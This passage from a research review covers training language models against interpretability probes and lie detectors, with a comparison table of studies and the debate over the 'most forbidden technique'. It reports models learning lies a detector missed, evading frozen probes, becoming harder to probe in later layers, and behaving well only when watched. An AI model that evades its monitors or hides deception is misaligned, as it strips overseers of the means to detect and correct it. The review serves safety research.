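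Even without training, the original model achieved a reduction of roughly 31% with the same claim detectors and added corrections, so the probes were useful as monitors as well as rewards. Using the probes for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for checking the claims with Gemini 2.5 Pro and web search. However, Gemini both labelled the data for the probes and judged the final results, so any consistent errors it made could have affected both. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand to reduce this risk.

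A probe that reads the original model's activations can still fail. Cundy and Gleave's detector read those activations, and the trained model learned to write lies the detector missed. But their labels rewarded an undetected lie more than the truth, while Prasad and colleagues trained their probes to reward accurate corrections. How much the model is rewarded when the probe errs may matter as much as whether the probe is frozen.

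The conditions for success therefore differ with how the score enters training.

| Study | Use of the score | Conduct improved | Mainly the score improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* | Gradients through the probe | Updated probes | Frozen probes |
| Cundy and Gleave | Labels for reinforcement learning | Detector catches over 90% of lies, or strong KL penalty | Detector catches under 70% of lies and KL penalty is weak |
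| Wehner and Fritz | Choice of answers for DPO | Probably, with a frozen probe | Not observed |
| Prasad and colleagues | Reward from the original model's activations | Modestly, without added corrections | Not observed |

Bhalla and colleagues used such scores for a different purpose. They subtracted the score s for an unwanted trait from the ordinary reward r:

r′ = r − λ·s

The correction cancels the reward that a model would otherwise get for the trait, and λ sets the correction's strength. To test it, the researchers added traits such as overconfidence to 5% of the training prompts. The correction substantially reduced the traits, as did steering the model towards the trait during training, which reduces the pressure on the model to learn it. The researchers knew which trait to remove, so the results don't show how the method would handle an unknown one.

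### The dispute over training on interpretability signals

Some people in AI safety think developers should not train models this way at all. Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, argues that they should train a model on its outputs and never on what interpretability tools reveal about how it produced them. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the reason in 2022, writing that optimising against a detector of bad thoughts produces some better thoughts and some that are harder to detect. The developer would then have lost the tool needed to tell which had happened. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes Yudkowsky's passage, then defends a limited form of such training.

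Developers keep test data out of training for the same reason. A probe that nobody has trained against can serve as an independent check, even on a model whose answers all look good. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* also argues that if developers keep removing the bad behaviour they can detect while further training creates more, the behaviour that survives will increasingly be the kind they can't detect.

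In *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, Nanda (2026) replies that all training optimises some imperfect measure, and that only experiments can show whether internal measures are especially dangerous. Internal measures might help developers specify things that outputs don't reveal, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching. Nanda also doubts that interpretability is yet reliable enough for safety checks to depend on it. He defends the research but leaves open whether developers should use these methods on their most advanced models.

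A commenter on the essay objected that companies may adopt a useful method before anyone has shown that it is safe. The commenter argued that if training on internal signals makes bad behaviour disappear, the model may have learned to hide it, and that the burden of proof should lie with those who use the method. Nanda answered that interpretability includes many tools, so one could remain reliable after another failed. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* likewise argues that the main danger is training on every reliable monitoring method at once.

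Commercial interests have sharpened the dispute. Prasad and colleagues work at Goodfire, a company that has included their method in a training platform. Goodfire's *Intentional design* presents interpretability as a way to see and control what a model learns from each piece of data. Some critics fear that selling such methods to leading AI companies would weaken the tools that others need for safety checks.

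Training a model on a probe can improve its conduct as measured by other tests, so it doesn't always just teach the model to evade the probe. But with frozen probes and with Cundy and Gleave's weaker detectors, ordinary training led to evasion without anyone intending it. Other research has found that attackers who deliberately target such detectors can defeat them.

In experiments so far, regularly updated probes changed the model's conduct where frozen ones failed, and fresh probes still worked afterwards. Nanda had expected updated probes to be riskier than frozen ones, because they put pressure on the model to become hard to probe in general. The experiments lasted only 30 to 50 steps, on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. When the researchers refitted the probe from scratch after every step, harmfulness became harder to detect in some later layers, which is the kind of change Nanda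 feared. Nobody has tested whether this change would spread over a training run thousands of times longer.

All of these studies also measured conduct that a judge could recognise in the text, because a better score alone would not show that behaviour had improved. The strongest argument for probes concerns models that give good-looking answers for bad reasons. A developer could not tell from a falling probe score alone whether such a model had become more honest or better at concealment. They would need other evidence, such as knowledge of a hidden motive that researchers had deliberately trained into the model.
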